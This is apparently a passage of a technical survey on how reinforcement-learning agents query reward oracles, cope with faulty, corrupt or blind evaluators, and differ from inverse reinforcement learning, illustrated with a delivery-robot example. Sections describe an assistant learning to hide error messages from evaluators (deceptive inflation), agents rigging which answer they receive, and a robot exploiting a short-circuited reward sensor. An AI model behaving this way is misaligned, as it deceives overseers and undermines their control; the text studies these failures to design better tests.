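In an environment with several states, some rewards are not worth querying even if the agent knows nothing about them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess. Every game passes through it exactly once, so its reward adds the same amount to every policy's return. Similarly, if the delivery robot did not know that a delivery earns +10, it would have no reason to ask when choosing between the two routes, because both end in a delivery.

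They built this idea into an environment called "long-Y", a corridor of states that forks at the end. The agent can't avoid the corridor, so only the two states after the fork deserve a query. To find such states, an agent can compare two versions of itself in simulation, one that knows the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and one that does not. The average difference in performance is the value of information for that state and action. The agent then queries it up to

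$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \times E \times \text{value of information}}{c}$$

times, where $E$ is the number of episodes left and $k$ sets how eager the agent is to ask. In the corridor the two versions do equally well, so $N$ is zero.

Krueger and colleagues compared the value-of-information method with one that queries every state and action equally often, using simulations to choose how often. They ran both for 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10. As they expected, the value-of-information method did better in long-Y. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it collected more reward than the other method but made so many queries that it did worse overall. At the higher cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agents started with rather optimistic beliefs about the rewards. The researchers warned against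 treating these results as a rigorous comparison, and they tried only one value of $k$.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues took the same idea much further in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. It has time for only four moves, and two routes might be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. To choose a route, the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, though it would have to ask about all four foods to get an accurate picture of the person's tastes.

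Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer should tell it most about that difference, and updates its beliefs.

In one set of experiments, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. It could ask for ratings of 20 short clips of behaviour. The table gives the estimated regret of the policy it learned, averaged over 30 runs.

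| How the agent chose its 20 questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To learn most about the difference between two policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Agents that tried to learn as much as possible about the reward function did no better than agents that asked at random. The successful agent knew the parts of the reward that affected its decision, though its overall model of the reward was not necessarily more accurate.

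Lindner and colleagues tested their method on a set of standard simulated robots, with 1,400 comparisons between clips. It learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few cases. It also took longer to run. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with this method and two to three hours with the simpler ones.

The method chooses the question whose answer would remove the most uncertainty, but it does not determine whether any question is worth $c$. To decide that, a tester would need to convert the reduction in uncertainty into reward and compare it with $c$. Lindner and colleagues also designed the method to find a good policy in a single environment, and they acknowledge that the reward model it learns may not carry over well to others. If someone moves the walls so that the robot must choose between the cherry and the pear, it needs the answers to the two questions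 it skipped. A test with an oracle-free phase in new rooms could therefore penalise an agent for asking efficiently in the old ones.

### Why ordinary exploration never asks

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains why several popular learning algorithms do not learn on their own that asking questions is useful, even though they have ways of exploring.

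An agent that already knows its environment never needs to ask, since asking would only lower its score by $c$. *Optimism*, a common exploration method, has the agent act as if everything uncertain were as good as it could plausibly be. *Thompson sampling* has it draw one possible environment at random from its beliefs and act as if that were the real one. In both cases the agent plans for an environment that it treats as known, so it never asks. A simple trial-and-error learner also fails, because taking an action and asking to see the reward always scores $c$ less than taking the same action without asking, so it learns not to ask.

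Schulze and Evans instead treated the agent's beliefs as part of the state. Asking then becomes an action that moves the agent to a state where it knows more, and the agent can plan for it like any other action. They started from BAMCP, an existing planning method that draws possible environments from the agent's beliefs, simulates many futures in them, and builds a tree of the choices that turn out well. With unlimited simulations, BAMCP would find the best plan.

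BAMCP asked far too few questions. A question is worth asking only if the agent then uses the answer, but the simulated agent often acted almost at random after asking, so the planner undervalued questions. Because the real agent then didn't ask, it gained no experience that could improve the simulations. In Schulze and Evans's modified version, BAMCP++, the simulated agent learns from the simulated answers, and the planner runs several simulations before judging whether a question was useful.

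The first test of BAMCP and BAMCP++ used two arms that paid out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5, and 200,000 simulations. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With more than 15 rounds to play, BAMCP++ came close to the score of an agent that queries three times and otherwise always picks the better arm. With 15 rounds, the planner still wrongly rated not querying above querying after 100,000 simulations.

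They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler agents on larger problems. "First-$N$" queries the reward the first $N$ times it tries each action in each state. The other agent uses a version of the mind-changing rule. In "Late Fork", only the last choice matters, as in long-Y. In "Early Fork", the agent chooses its path at the start, so every reward along the way matters.

| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-$N$ | Mind-changing rule |
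|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

These are average returns after query costs, on forks of length five. The planner did best on the random environments and when there was little time to make up for wasted questions. It did worst on the longest problem, which took 250 steps and had far more possible futures, with the same number of simulations per step. First-$N$ did well partly because rewards were about equally noisy in all these environments, so one value of $N$ suited every action. Tucker and colleagues later pointed out that BAMCP++ takes far more computation than their own bandit algorithms, and that Schulze and Evans had tested it on bandits for at most 40 rounds.

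An agent that asks too few questions may be indifferent to its true reward, or it may have planned too few steps ahead to see what an answer would be worth. A tester can distinguish these explanations by shortening the task or lowering the query cost $c$ and checking whether the agent starts to ask.

### When something else decides what the agent sees

In the problems above, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It adds a second process, the *monitor*, which has its own states, actions and rewards and determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. The supervisor who leaves the room is one example of a monitor, and an agent might be able to do something to call them back.

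At each step, the environment produces a reward $r^E$ and the monitor produces a reward $r^M$, which is usually negative when the agent asks for something. The agent always sees $r^M$ but may see a blank instead of $r^E$. It should still maximise the discounted sum of $r^E + r^M$. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can ask at any time and $r^M = -c$ when it does.

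Some of these problems have no solution that an agent could recognise. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* sorts them by considering every reward function that would look the same to the agent:

- In a *solvable* problem, at least one policy is best under all of these reward functions.
- In an *unsolvable* problem, no policy is best under all of them.
- In a *hopeless* problem, which is an extreme kind of unsolvable problem, every policy is best under at least one of them.

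If the delivery robot can never find out whether the paint is wet, its problem is unsolvable, because the best route depends on it. The robot can still use its probabilities to choose sensibly, but it can never confirm that it chose well. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a problem is unsolvable if even one reward always stays hidden. Under the first definition, a hidden reward doesn't make the problem unsolvable if the agent would collect it on any route.

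Optimism fails here too, even without a penalty for asking. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, explain this with their button example, in which a small coin lies near the agent and a large one at the far end of a corridor. An optimistic agent at first believes both coins are worth a lot, so it goes to the nearer one. Normally it would see a disappointing reward, lower its estimate and try the other coin. If the reward is hidden, nothing corrects the estimate, so the agent keeps returning to the small coin. It also has no reason to press the button, because pressing it carries a penalty and the agent already believes it knows the best plan.

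Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's own method separates exploring from earning reward, and tries every state and action as evenly as it can. When the least-tried action falls too far behind, the agent goes to try it, using separate estimates that cover only how to reach places. The agent can always see whether it has arrived, so hidden rewards don't disrupt its learning of these estimates. The researchers compared the method with five others over 100 runs of each task, and only theirs found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every environment and under every monitor. The purely optimistic agent settled on a worse policy even when non-zero rewards were hidden at random only half the time.

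Kazemipour and colleagues improved on this the following year with an agent that is optimistic about rewards it has seen but assumes the worst about those it has never seen. Pessimism alone would stop the agent from investigating, so it also uses some episodes to look for hidden rewards. The new method beat the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and performed about equally on the other five. In one task, some cells had a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The new agent learned to avoid these cells, while the older one kept walking through them.

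They also proved a limit on how long their agent can keep making poor choices. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward when the agent tries to, so it doubles if the oracle answers half as often. In their experiments, the agent still learned the right policy when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, though much more slowly. It needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked. Testers should therefore decide whether to tell the agent when the oracle is likely to answer, and report their decision, since this alone can change the score.

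All of these agents keep a separate record for every state, which is impossible in a large environment. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* describes agents that use neural networks to estimate rewards in unfamiliar situations. A simulated robot waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid and can ask to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. One version learned to predict rewards and used its predictions whenever a reward was missing. It soon stopped asking and carried on watering. Another version treated every missing reward as zero and never stopped asking. A third ignored steps with missing rewards and learned to ask only when it watered a plant. All three had the same oracle and the same penalty for asking, so how often they asked depended on how they handled missing rewards.

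Prediction also helped where the robot could not query its reward. In another version of the task, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This version is unsolvable by the formal definition, because the plants on the right might need to stay dry and the robot sees nothing that would rule this out. The robot generalized from the left half to the right and watered the plants about equally well in both.

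The same assumption caused damage when the researchers added cacti to the right half, where watering one carried a hidden penalty of 1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often. To fix this, the researchers trained 500 reward models, which tended to disagree about unfamiliar plants, and chose policies that did well according to the most pessimistic models in a random sample. In a test with new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half, the most cautious robot watered one of them about a fifth as often as the original robot had, and watered familiar plants slightly more. Some of the new plants might have needed water, but the robot could not ask whether they did.

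## What happens when the oracle is wrong or can be influenced?

An answer was worth 2.4 to the delivery robot only because the reward oracle was always right. A tester can build four kinds of fault into an oracle. It can make random mistakes, each independent of the others. It can make systematic mistakes, getting the same kind of question wrong every time. It can fail to answer. Or its answers can depend on the agent's actions, which lets the agent influence them. The agent needs some idea of which fault it faces, because asking again works well against random mistakes but is dangerous when the mistakes are systematic.

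### Random errors

Suppose the oracle gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of the patch or how often the robot asks. Over the hundred rooms, it will on average answer "safe" for 72 of the 80 harmless patches and "wet" for the other 8, and "wet" for 18 of the 20 wet patches and "safe" for the other 2. A robot that follows every answer earns 72 × 8 + 26 × 5 − 2 × 12 = 682 before query costs, or 6.82 per delivery. The long route earns 5 per delivery, so the value of information falls from 2.4 to 1.82.

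A wrong answer loses the robot 3 if the patch is harmless and 17 if it is wet. With an error rate of $e$, an answer is therefore worth

$$2.4 - (0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 17)\,e = 2.4 - 5.8e,$$

which reaches zero at an error rate of about 41%. An oracle that is wrong every time is worth 2.4 again to a robot that knows this, since it can do the opposite of what the answer suggests.

The robot can also ask three times and go with the majority, which is right 97.2% of the time and raises the value of information to 2.24. The two extra answers together add only 0.42, so at a query cost of 1 the robot should ask just once. But they also cut the expected number of damaged floors from 2 to about 0.6, so a tester who gives floor damage more weight than the reward function does might want the robot to ask all three times.

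### Systematic errors

Now suppose that the oracle judges patches through a camera that cannot pick up wet paint, so it always answers "safe". The robot doesn't know this and still assumes independent errors of 10%. After three answers of "safe", it puts the risk of wet paint at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1^3}{0.2 \times 0.1^3 + 0.8 \times 0.9^3} \approx 0.03\%.$$

The risk is still 20%, because the answers contained no information.

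With the original figures, one answer is enough to send the robot across, and the other two only waste queries. Repeated queries do more harm when the possible damage is greater. If wet paint did damage worth 1,000, the robot should cross only when the risk is below 0.3%. It estimates the risk at 2.7% after one "safe" answer and 0.31% after two, so it still takes the long route. The third answer sends it across, where the true average is −192 per crossing. Caution makes this worse because a careful robot asks more often before doing something dangerous.

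A robot does better if it allows for the possibility that the oracle is blind. The table assumes that the robot gives this a 10% chance and otherwise expects independent errors of 10%.

| "Safe" answers in a row about one patch | Estimated risk, assuming independent errors | Estimated risk, allowing for a blind oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3.2% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | 5.7% |
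| 30 | Practically 0% | 15% |

If the robot has a little doubt about the oracle, its estimate never falls much below 3%. After that, more answers of "safe" raise the estimate, because a working oracle would probably have made a mistake by then, so an uninterrupted run of "safe" suggests that the oracle is broken.

The robot can also compare answers across rooms. An oracle with 10% random errors should answer "wet" in 26 out of 100 rooms. It would go ten rooms in a row without answering "wet" about 5% of the time, and twenty in a row about 0.2% of the time.

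### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how well any agent can cope with such errors. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a corruption function $C$ that turns the true reward for a state into the reward the agent sees:

$$\hat{r}(s) = C_s\big(r^*(s)\big).$$

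All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1, and in other states it may leave the reward unchanged. The agent knows neither $r^*$ nor $C$, and its regret is measured only in true reward.

Everitt and colleagues first prove that if the agent cannot rule out any reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which a state worth $r^*$ is worth $1 - r^*$ instead. The second environment's corruption function is chosen so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards in both, and therefore must behave the same way in both. Over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so a higher reward in one means an equally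 lower reward in the other. The household robot may suspect that the reward for the shower is corrupt, but the reward for baking cakes could just as well be the corrupt one.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. Even then, an agent that maximises the reward it sees can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a more careful agent that treats the reward it sees only as evidence about the true one. With ten risky states, of which only two are corrupt, both can lose 0.9 per step when the most they could earn is 1. The careful agent cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever state looks best on the evidence, which may be a corrupt one.

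### Asking from somewhere else

In these environments, the agent can learn about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the sensor fails in the shower, the agent cannot use readings from elsewhere to detect the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered agents that can also learn about a state's reward from other states. They proved that such an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, most of the observations must be right because at most $q$ can be wrong.

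The smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. From both states, the agent observes that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. If either value were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can be certain of both values. An ordinary agent, which observes a state's reward only while in that state, would see the same two numbers but could rule out only one of the four possible reward functions.

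This is a good argument for letting an agent question an oracle instead of only showing it rewards as it acts. The household robot can leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen. But the proof assumes that mistakes depend on where the agent is when it asks, not on what it asks about. The blind oracle violates this assumption because its answer about wet paint is equally wrong from every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a supervisor's own misjudgements probably call for different assumptions.

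### Aiming for less than the best

For agents that cannot cross-check, Everitt and colleagues examined *quantilisation*, an earlier idea of Jessica Taylor's. The agent visits every state, makes a list of those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. If corrupt states are rare and good ones are plentiful, it will probably pick a good one. With at most $q$ corrupt states out of $|S|$ and the best choice of $\delta$, its average regret per step is at most

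$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

A test of the idea used a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
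|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilising agents did far better on average, but their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.8, which the formula gives for this grid, worked best with four goals and hardly at all with one.

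For a safety test, the exploration is more worrying than the averages. The cross-checking agent and the quantilising agent both start by visiting every state, and the theory assumes that they can always get back to where they were. That assumption rules out irreversible harm, so these results don't apply to a robot that can ruin a floor while learning which rewards to believe.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

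A human oracle may give wrong answers because it sees too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user watches its log. The user compares two attempts that both ran into an error, and prefers the one in which the assistant hid the error message, because its log looks clean. An assistant that learns from such comparisons learns to hide errors.

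Lang and colleagues write $G$ for the true total reward of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the total that the evaluator expects, given what they saw. Training on the evaluator's choices produces a policy that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$. If this policy gets less true reward than the best policy, and a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, then the policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its performance look better than it was. In overjustification, it gives up true reward to make a good impression. The evaluator can't measure either, but a tester who knows the true reward can, by recording $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ for each attempt.

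Lang and colleagues also asked what an agent could learn if it knew what the evaluator would believe after each observation. The agent could then infer the rewards from the evaluator's choices. In some cases it recovers $G$ up to an additive constant, which doesn't change the best policy. In others, some ambiguity remains, and it may be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this theory further and gives a simple example. An evaluator scores four pieces of code based on security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and a learner tries to infer how much weight the evaluator gives each feature. Only one piece has a security hole, and the evaluator misses it. The scores are then compatible with any weight on security holes, including a positive one, so the learner might conclude that the evaluator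 likes them.

A fifth piece of code looks exactly like the piece with the hidden hole, except that the evaluator notices the hole. The difference between the two scores is the weight the evaluator gives to security holes. The learner can use that weight to correct the score for the piece whose hole the evaluator missed.

The learner can do this only if it knows what the evaluator missed, which is a strong assumption. The 2025 paper relaxes it somewhat by letting the learner use a broader model of the evaluator, as long as that model can represent the evaluator's actual beliefs and values and adds no ambiguity of its own.

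In both papers, the agent already knows what happened and models the evaluator to work out what the evaluator wants. The delivery robot could learn that paint on the floor is bad by showing the blind oracle a visible trail of paint, but it would still need help to tell whether the patch in front of it was wet.

### Missing answers

Everitt and colleagues' model also allows for a blank, as monitored Markov decision processes do. If answers go missing at random, the robot learns nothing from a blank and has only lost a query. But the chance of an answer may depend on what the answer would have been. Suppose that an attendant replies 90% of the time when a patch is wet but only 40% of the time when it is harmless, perhaps because harmless patches don't seem worth a reply. When no reply comes, the risk is

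$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = 4\%,$$

and the robot should cross. If the two reply rates were the other way round, silence would mean a 60% risk. A tester who builds in missing answers therefore has to decide what they depend on, and whether the agent can find out.

### Answers the agent can steer

Everitt and colleagues left open the case in which the agent's own actions affect the corruption. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a closely related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor gives 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother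 will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother, even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. It is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. They also define a stricter condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the reward function, and the agent merely finds out about it. In symbols, after a history $h$ of actions and observations, the probability of a reward function $R$ is

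$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ runs over the possible environments. The agent's actions can change what it knows about $\mu$ but not which $R$ goes with it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still give an agent a reason to change its reward. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward if its opponent wins instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the change, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

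Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small gridworld. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn has a penalty of 0.1. The father is nearby and the mother is further away. Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent with one whose learning process was uninfluenceable.

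| What the agent knows about the parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | True reward of the uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, and the parents may disagree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
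| Only that they agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent goes out of its way to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because its learning process counts only answers it has received. In the second, it avoids asking because it knows the answer would be "doctor". Until it asks, its learning process treats the two careers as equally likely, and half the banker's reward is more than the doctor's full reward.

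The uninfluenceable agent aims for the reward it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues explain this using a message in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone will write there in an hour can write the message itself. Doing this doesn't help an agent that must maximise what someone *would* have written if nobody had switched it on.

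The drawback of using an uninfluenceable process is that designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can change while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

A learning process that the agent cannot steer may still be dangerous. *Learning desiderata*, a post from the same line of work, lists three aims: the agent should want to learn, it should not push its learning towards a particular result, and it should do no damage while learning. A robot that tests every patch by driving over it meets only the first two.

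Armstrong and Leike had earlier studied this kind of learning as "interactive inverse reinforcement learning". Other researchers now use the term for learners that work alongside a person and affect what that person does, as in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026). Such influence can be useful. In the experiments in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a learner estimated its partner's reward more accurately when it deliberately changed the situation to see how the partner would respond. A test should therefore look for agents that affect the oracle's answer without learning anything from it, and not penalise an agent just for affecting its oracle.

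### Choosing whom to ask

When several oracles are available, the agent also has to choose between them, and the more often it will use the answer, the more an oracle's accuracy matters. Suppose that an expert is always right and each question to them subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, while a colleague is wrong 10% of the time and each question subtracts 0.3. For a single delivery, asking the expert gains the robot 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, and asking the colleague gains it 1.82 − 0.3 = 1.52. For 50 deliveries past the same patch, asking the expert once gains it 119, and asking the colleague once gains it about 91.

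*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies this choice for teachers who compare two options. It uses a standard model of human error, in which a teacher picks option $A$ over option $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r^*(A) - r^*(B))}}.$$

A teacher with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better option, and one with $\beta = 0$ picks at random. Under this model, teachers make most of their mistakes when the options are close in value. If the patch is harmless, the short route is better by 3, and a teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ wrongly picks the long one about 18% of the time. If the patch is wet, the long route is better by 17, and the same teacher is wrong only about once in 5,000 comparisons. This teacher is wrong nearly 15% of the time overall, more often than the colleague, but hardly any of the mistakes ruin a floor. An answer from this teacher is therefore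 worth 1.96, compared with 1.82 for one from the colleague. An agent that ranked teachers by error rate alone would wrongly choose the colleague.

That model assumes that the agent knows each teacher's $\beta$ from the start. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) drops this assumption, gives each teacher a separate query cost, and includes a procedure for estimating $\beta$. The agent needs some such procedure because $\beta$ multiplies the difference in reward, so inconsistent answers could mean either that the teacher is careless or that the options have similar rewards. The agent can tell which by using a comparison where it already knows how much better one option is.

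### Faults to include, and how to score distrust

A test should include each of the four faults separately, as Lee and colleagues did with their simulated teachers. It should also include the same rooms with a reliable oracle, because an agent should distrust the oracle only when it is bad. The table shows two simple robots' scores over the hundred rooms at a query cost of 1, with the number of damaged floors in brackets.

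| Robot | Reliable oracle | 10% random errors | Blind oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks and follows the answer | 640 (0) | 582 (2) | 300 (20) |
| Never asks and takes the long route | 500 (0) | 500 (0) | 500 (0) |

With a blind oracle, the robot can do no better than take the long route, but it still has a regret of 240 compared with an agent that knows which patches are wet. To score distrust of the oracle fairly, the tester should compare the robot with an agent that knows how the oracle fails but not which patches are wet. By that standard, the robot that never asks has no regret with the blind oracle and a regret of 140 with the reliable one.

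To do well with both oracles, the robot needs to tell them apart. The tester could put a patch at the entrance that the robot already knows is wet, so that asking about it shows at once whether the oracle is blind. If half the buildings have a blind oracle and half a reliable one, a robot that starts with this question averages 569. The robot that always follows the answers averages 470, and the one that never asks averages 500. An agent that skips the check may not have considered that its oracle could be blind. The tester should therefore count the question as a good one, even though the agent already knows the patch is wet.

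Influence is harder to score because an agent that avoids unwelcome answers can look like one that just rarely asks questions. The tester can distinguish them with two sets of rooms in which an answer from a reliable oracle is worth the same amount, 1.7, but would change the robot's plans in opposite directions. In the first set, a patch is wet with probability 0.1, so the robot would cross without asking, and an answer can only stop it. In the second, the probability is about 0.43, so the robot would take the long route without asking, and an answer can only allow it to cross. A robot that asks to gain information should ask equally often in both sets, so one that asks only in the second is looking for permission to cross.

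## How does asking an oracle differ from inverse reinforcement learning?

The delivery robot could also try to learn about the patch by watching a person make the same deliveries. If the person always takes the long route, the robot might conclude that the patch is wet paint. This is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In IRL, the robot has to work out which rewards would explain the person's choices, whereas an oracle tells it the reward directly.

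### From behaviour to reward

An IRL method starts with demonstrations, which are records of what somebody did. It also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward leads to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined the three models that most such methods use:

- An *optimal* demonstrator always takes the best action.
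- A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. For two options, this is the formula given earlier for teachers, with the same $\beta$.
- A *maximum causal entropy* demonstrator gives up some reward to keep their behaviour varied. This roughly fits people who avoid fragile plans, such as a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections.

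The learner then applies Bayes' rule to its candidate reward functions. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations,

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\,P(r),$$

so a reward function gains probability if it made the observed behaviour likely.

Suppose the person earns the same rewards as the robot and can see whether the patch is wet. The long route also passes a window, and half of all people enjoy the view, which adds 4 to the route's value for them. The robot assumes that the person acts optimally.

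| Explanation | Probability at first | Long route, for the person | Short route, for the person | Probability after one long trip | After 100 long trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet paint | 0.2 | 5 (9 with the view) | −12 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Harmless, and the person enjoys the view | 0.4 | 9 | 8 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Harmless, and the person ignores the view | 0.4 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first trip rules out the last explanation. The other 99 trips add no information, because an optimal person would take the long route every time under either remaining explanation.

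The robot needs to know whether the patch is harmful. If it is harmless, the robot should take the short route and earn 8 instead of 5, because the view is worth nothing to a robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made a similar point about coffee in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

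The robot can tell the two explanations apart with one query about crossing the patch. At a risk of 1/3, a correct answer is worth $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ to the robot for a single delivery, whether it has watched one trip or a hundred.

A learner can also use a fixed rule to pick one reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell originally proposed choosing the reward function under which the demonstrator outperforms every alternative by a margin. In this example, wet paint gives the widest margin, because the long route then wins by at least 17 rather than by 1. This rule gives the robot a definite answer but no evidence that the answer is correct.

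### Why more demonstrations may not help

A reward function is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out every other reward function that would lead to different behaviour. In the window example, the reward function is not identifiable from the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative.

Suppose the robot models the person as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. Someone who prefers the long route only for the view would choose it about 73% of the time, while someone avoiding wet paint would choose it almost always. After ten long trips in a row, the robot puts the probability of wet paint at 92%, because someone who only wanted the view would probably have taken the short route at least once.

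This depends on the view being worth only 4. If the view is worth 20 to those who enjoy it, and the person ignores it whenever the paint is wet, the long route scores 25 to the short route's 8 in one case, and 5 to its −12 in the other. The long route wins by 17 both times, so the two explanations predict the same mistakes, and no number of observed trips can show which is right.

The first pair of rewards is the second with 20 added to both routes. The general version of this change is *potential shaping*, which turns a reward function $r$ into

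$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Along a path, the added terms cancel except at the ends, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can undo this ambiguity from expert behaviour alone, because the data would look identical either way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second source of ambiguity, which is that rewards in situations the demonstrator has no chance of reaching can be anything at all.

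None of this matters if the learner only has to make the same choices as the demonstrator in the same environment. Skalse and Abate proved that, under either model of an imperfect demonstrator, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank the policies in that environment in the same order. If the demonstrator is optimal, those reward functions have the same best policies but may rank the others differently.

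The learned reward can mislead the learner in a different environment. For example, an action might lead to one of two rooms with equal probability, with a reward that depends on the room. Behaviour reveals at most the average reward, so the learner can't tell whether both rooms are worth 0 or one is worth 1,000 and the other −1,000. If the odds shift to 51 to 49, the average stays at 0 in the first case but becomes 20 or −20 in the second. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models can guarantee good behaviour once the transition probabilities differ from those in training, however slightly. The same is true when the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

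These are worst-case results. A learner that considers rewards of 1,000 very unlikely may do well in the new environment, but that would be because of its prior beliefs, not the demonstrations.

Demonstrations in different environments can help distinguish between possible rewards. If somebody draws the blind, a person who took the long route for the view will switch to the short one, while a person avoiding wet paint will keep taking the long one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the demonstrations come from environments with linearly independent transition probabilities, even when the learner can't fully identify the reward.

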